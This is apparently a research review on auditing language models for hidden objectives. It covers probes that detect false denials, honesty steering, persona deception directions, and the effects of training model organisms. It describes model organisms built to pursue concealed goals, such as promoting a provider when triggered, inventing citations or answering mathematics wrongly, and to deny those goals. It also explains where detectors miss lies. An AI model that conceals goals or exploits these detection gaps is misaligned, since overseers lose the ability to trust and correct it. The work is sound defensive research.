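Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) tested whether activations can distinguish false denials of a hidden goal from true ones. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, each labelled for whether it contained a statement that the conversation itself showed to be false, such as a claim that contradicted an earlier tool result. The training did not require knowing a model's hidden goal.

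The probes were tested on eight model organisms based on Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a goal and deny it. One of these, "bird-labs", was built to separate lying from the wording of a denial. If the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about graphics processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. If the user is on the free tier, it behaves normally. On held-out questions, the model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 cases and never to free users. It told both groups that it had no such goal.

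The researchers removed the model's written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". For enterprise customers, where denying the Bird Labs goal is a lie, the scores separated these denials from honest denials of other goals with an AUC of 0.997. For free users, where the same denial is arguably true, the AUC was 0.745. At a threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free ones.

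A perfect lie detector would have an AUC of 0.5 for the free users, because both groups of denials would be honest. The higher figure suggests that the probe also responded to something other than lying, perhaps the topic of the question or a trace of the goal that remains when the model isn't pursuing it. An auditor should therefore ask the reference model the same questions before treating a high score as evidence of a lie.

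The table gives the AUC for all eight models. An activation oracle is a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations copied into it. The self-report column uses the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" when asked whether it was truthful. For the last column, an earlier turn contains an example of the hidden behaviour.

| Model's hidden behaviour | Probe | Activation oracle | Self-report | Probe, with an earlier example |
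|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Favours animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
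| Answers mathematics wrongly in English | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained these probes anew on each model organism's activations rather than keeping them frozen, so the results are closer to a test of re-extraction. They show that after concealment training, researchers can still use known falsehoods to build a detector that works on many of the model's lies about itself. The activation oracle is a better guide to what might survive unchanged, because its training used activations from the model without the hidden goals. It did about as well as the new probes or better on most of the models. However, it used activations from every layer and token and is far more complex than a single direction.

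A single direction would probably do worse. When the researchers applied their probes to the denials without the follow-up question, the best one, a small transformer that reads six layers, had a median AUC of 0.94 on the seven models other than bird-labs. Linear probes on single layers deep in the model had medians of 0.74 to 0.86. Linear probes are closer to a persona direction, although they are trained to classify falsehoods, whereas a persona direction is the difference between two averages.

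The selection of lies may also have made the test easier. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only denials where the model's reasoning showed the hidden goal, then removed that reasoning from the probe's input. Lies told without such reasoning may be harder to detect. Even with this selection, the probe caught a median of only 40% of lies at a 2% false-alarm rate, and 17% for the model that promotes itself. The self-report had the same median AUC as the probe, 0.91, so white-box access gave no clear advantage on average.

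Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which probes showed promise for detecting sleeper agents. A sleeper agent's trigger divides its behaviour into two distinct states, much as the customer's tier does in bird-labs, and probes may work particularly well on such models.

### Steering a concealing model towards honesty

In AuditBench, adding an honesty direction did not help an agent identify models' hidden behaviours, although it might make a model reveal its objective if the model still represents honesty. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 22.3% when it could also see answers steered towards honesty.

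The cause may have been the particular honesty vector rather than the models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports replacing it with one extracted from a new set of contrasting examples and using a steering rule that accounts for the activation's existing projection. With both changes, the agent succeeded in 83% to 91% of runs on the AuditBench models trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original honesty vector.

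An honesty direction can have a large effect on a model trained not to confess, so if one such vector fails, that is weak evidence that training has destroyed the direction. The experiment compared steering methods rather than directions from before and after training, so it doesn't show how far the honesty direction had moved. It also didn't cover the models trained on transcripts, which are harder to audit.

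### Deceptive characters and power-seeking

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) is the work closest in method to persona directions, but it did not use models with a trained hidden objective. Mahadik and Skapars had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged each character's activations over its answers to ten questions, then took the difference between the two groups as a deception direction. They also used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the characters varied most.

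The first principal component clearly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. Both this component and the deception direction also distinguished deceptive from honest answers, to some extent, in five datasets not used to extract them. Probes that Mahadik and Skapars trained on only the first three components usually transferred between datasets better than probes trained on the full activations. Results with Llama 3 8B were broadly similar.

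This supports using characters to find a deception direction that isn't tied to one kind of lie. But these characters were deceptive because they were prompted to be, and the default assistant's activations lay close to those of the honest characters. A model with a hidden objective might lie while playing that default assistant. If its activations stayed near the honest group, a detector based on this direction would miss the lie.

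The five sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes trained on one group transferred poorly to the other. A direction for one kind of sycophancy may therefore give a low reading on another kind, even in a model that hasn't changed.

A small independent project looked at a different mismatch between a direction and a goal. It fine-tuned two layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian character in a workplace, after removing examples that openly suggested malice. A judge then scored the model's answers for power-seeking and overt misalignment, each from 1 to 100, in areas such as planning, resource allocation and shutdown. The average scores were 54 for power-seeking and 46 for overt misalignment.

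The project concluded that power-seeking and misalignment are separate traits, and that a model could seek power without showing much misalignment. An 8-point gap is modest support for this, since overt misalignment was also substantial. If the conclusion is right, a model that is strategically accumulating influence could score low on an "evil" direction. The project did not test such a direction or train the model to hide anything.

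The project computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations as each read its own answers. Adding this vector to the original model at its natural size changed little. At three to five times that size, power-seeking rose sharply, and some answers switched between a benevolent tone and a manipulative one. The project did not test random vectors of the same size for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of this was specific to power-seeking.

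### Four explanations for an unchanged reading

If an auditor measures a trait in a suspect model along a frozen direction and finds no change from the reference model, the suspect model may have no hidden objective, one unrelated to the trait, or one active only in some contexts. Or the direction may no longer measure the trait in that model. The table shows what the auditor should expect in each case.

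| Explanation | When the auditor openly asks for the trait | Across many different contexts | Compared with a harmlessly trained control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden objective | Reading rises as it did before training | Reading stays unchanged | No unexplained differences in behaviour |
| Objective unrelated to the trait | Reading rises as it did before training | Reading stays unchanged | Unusual behaviour that scores low for the trait |
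| Objective active only in some contexts | Reading rises as it did before training | Reading rises in those contexts | Unusual behaviour in the same contexts |
| Direction no longer works | Reading rises much less, although the trait is visible in the text | Readings mean little | Either result is possible |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A direction may have stopped working in a model whose objective is also unrelated to the trait, so the auditor should check the direction first.

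As a positive control, the auditor instructs both models to show the trait and then to avoid it, using questions not used to extract the direction. A judge confirms that the answers differ as intended. Suppose the frozen direction separates the two sets of answers by 3.0 standard deviations in the reference model. If the separation in the suspect model is 2.8, the direction still detects open displays of the trait. If it is 0.4 while the judge sees as much of the trait as before, the direction has failed, and the auditor can re-extract it to see whether a replacement would work.

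This control is inconclusive if the suspect model refuses to show the trait. In that case, the auditor should have both models read prewritten examples. The control should also use the same system prompt as the original measurement, because Nutter and colleagues' truth probe did noticeably worse when the prompt named PRISM-4.

Passing the positive control shows that the direction detects the trait when a model displays it openly, but the trait may look different when a model conceals it. To test this, researchers could use a similar training method to give a copy of the reference model a related objective and teach it to deny having it. If the frozen direction detects the trait in this copy, a low reading in the suspect model becomes much more informative. The experiments of Hollinsworth and colleagues are a partial example, because the researchers knew which denials were lies.

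**Testing more contexts.** A small set of prompts can easily miss a hidden objective. If the objective is active on 0.5% of prompts, there is a 56% chance (0.995¹¹⁵) that it is active on none of 115 randomly chosen prompts, the number Nghiem and colleagues used in their monitor. A 95% chance of including at least one active prompt requires about 600 prompts, and a single high reading may not stand out. The auditor should therefore vary the likely triggers, including the user's identity, the language, the topic and the system prompt, and examine the readings for each group separately. In bird-labs, one line of the system prompt determines whether the model lies or answers honestly.

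It can be hard to distinguish an inactive objective from a failed detector, as with the model that answers mathematics wrongly. The probe's AUC on this model was 0.63 when the conversation contained only questions about the goal, and 0.93 when an earlier turn contained an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues infer that the model may represent itself as having the goal only when it has just acted on it. This model was also the hardest to read with the activation oracle, which fits that explanation.

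But the example also changes the task by putting evidence of the behaviour in the conversation, and the probe was trained on falsehoods that a conversation exposes. The probe also improved on all the other models, including those on which it already worked well. The researchers could test whether the added evidence explains the improvement by having the original model read the same transcripts. If the probe's scores on that model rose just as much, the probe would be responding to the text and not to what the model represents about itself.

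**Looking for an unrelated objective.** When the direction passes its control and the reading is flat in every context, the auditor needs a method that does not start from the trait, such as the model diffing described in the previous section. If that method finds an unusual behaviour, a judge can score the behaviour for the trait. A low score would confirm the flat reading.

The auditor could also use a dishonesty direction to look for an unrelated objective, because the model may lie about it when asked. The auditor could ask both models about a long list of possible goals and look for denials that score unusually high on this direction only in the suspect model. This could fail if the list omits the real goal, or if the model denies it sincerely, as in the example of Alice and Bob.

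**Concluding that there is no objective.** No single test can establish this. The auditor can only rule out the other explanations and estimate how often the whole procedure would have missed something. Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 20%, and the procedure detects 60% of comparable model organisms and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless models. If it finds nothing, the chance becomes

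(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

This is about half the initial figure, but far from zero. The calculation will be misleading unless the 60% comes from models that resemble the suspect model.

Researchers who use model organisms to estimate detection rates need to check that the behaviour is present. Six AuditBench models failed this check in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. A low trait reading in one of those models might be correct, so it should not count against the direction.

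### Are the model organisms too damaged?

Most of this evidence comes from model organisms. The training that installs a hidden objective can also damage a model in unrelated ways, so a detector's success or failure may not carry over to an ordinary model.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check that a model shows the intended behaviour, that it keeps its general abilities, and that its writing and activations look normal on unrelated prompts. They tested two published sets of model organisms for these properties.

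One set of models, based on Gemma 2 2B, followed hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. In a sample of 80, the models had 86% of the original model's score for chat quality. Their written reasoning scored only 47% on a scale where 100% means a judge could not tell it from the original model's. Retraining the models on the same rules with DPO recovered much of both losses.

The damage also affected the logit lens, an interpretability tool that converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they would predict. After retraining, the logit lens tended to become more useful for finding the hidden rule in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most.

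Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a project that trained the same behaviours into OLMo-2-1B by different methods. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76), so damage to that knowledge had made the behaviour harder to find with this tool. But the models trained on synthetic documents had traces of the training topic in their activations on unrelated text, which would make the behaviour easier to find by model diffing. Damage can make a method look better or worse than it would on a realistic model.

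A persona direction could appear unstable only because fine-tuning damaged the model. Nutter and colleagues measured how decisively their models chose between pairs of items, on a scale where 100 means fully consistent preferences. Installing the hidden objective in the usual way lowered Qwen's score from 65 to 33 and Llama's from 85 to 42. If a persona direction failed in such a model, the cause might be this general loss of coherence rather than the hidden objective.

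Better training methods reduce this damage. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, followed by merging the trained model with the original:

W = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(trained)

W stands for the weights, and q sets how much of the training to keep. At q = 1 merging leaves the trained model unchanged, and at q = 0 it restores the original model. They also advise against routinely mixing in ordinary chat data. Although Minder, Dumas and colleagues had found that mixing in ordinary text weakens the traces in the activations, mixing in chat data lowered chat quality and made written reasoning less natural in some models.

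Merging complicates tests of stability. A smaller q changes the weights less, so a frozen direction will probably look more stable for that reason alone. Researchers should compare merged and unmerged models that show the hidden behaviour equally often.

Grafting also reduces the damage, leaving Qwen's preference score at 45 and Llama's at 73. However, the hidden behaviour was much weaker in the grafted Llama after installation, which could account for some of the difference. A separate experiment on false facts largely avoids this problem. Nutter and colleagues stopped the usual training early, when it had instilled the false facts in Qwen about as strongly as grafting had. The grafted model had a preference score of 60, close to the original 65, while the model trained the usual way scored 33.

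Some of the damage comes from the order of training and not from the hidden behaviour. Nutter and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen on the animal-welfare documents before a shortened post-training. This model treated invented things as real only slightly more than a control model did, while a model given the documents after post-training did so far more. The hidden behaviour was also weaker when the documents came first.

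Grafting may be less suitable for studying changes of character. When the researchers trained the chat model directly on bad medical or risky financial advice, 15% to 17% of its answers were misaligned. When they instead trained the base model on this advice and grafted the change in weights onto the chat model at normal strength, almost none were. Misalignment appeared only when they multiplied the change by about two and a half to three. They saw this problem only with conversational data. A grafted model with weak activation along the "evil" direction might therefore not have acquired the character.

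These methods address the objection about damage better than the objection about realism. A model can keep all its abilities and still have an objective that researchers wrote into its training data, whereas a real hidden objective might develop gradually during reinforcement learning. Nutter and colleagues acknowledge that a grafted objective may not arise from the same pressures and data as one in a production model.

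Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes can detect deception that no researcher deliberately installed. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. The team trained probes on unrelated falsehoods and used them to separate deceptive from truthful answers to 90 questions about these subjects. In all five models with at least 9 billion parameters, the probes had an AUC of 0.98 or higher. But the test used only answers that a judge rated as almost entirely false or almost entirely true, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The falsehoods were also about the outside world, and a model can tell such falsehoods without having a hidden objective.
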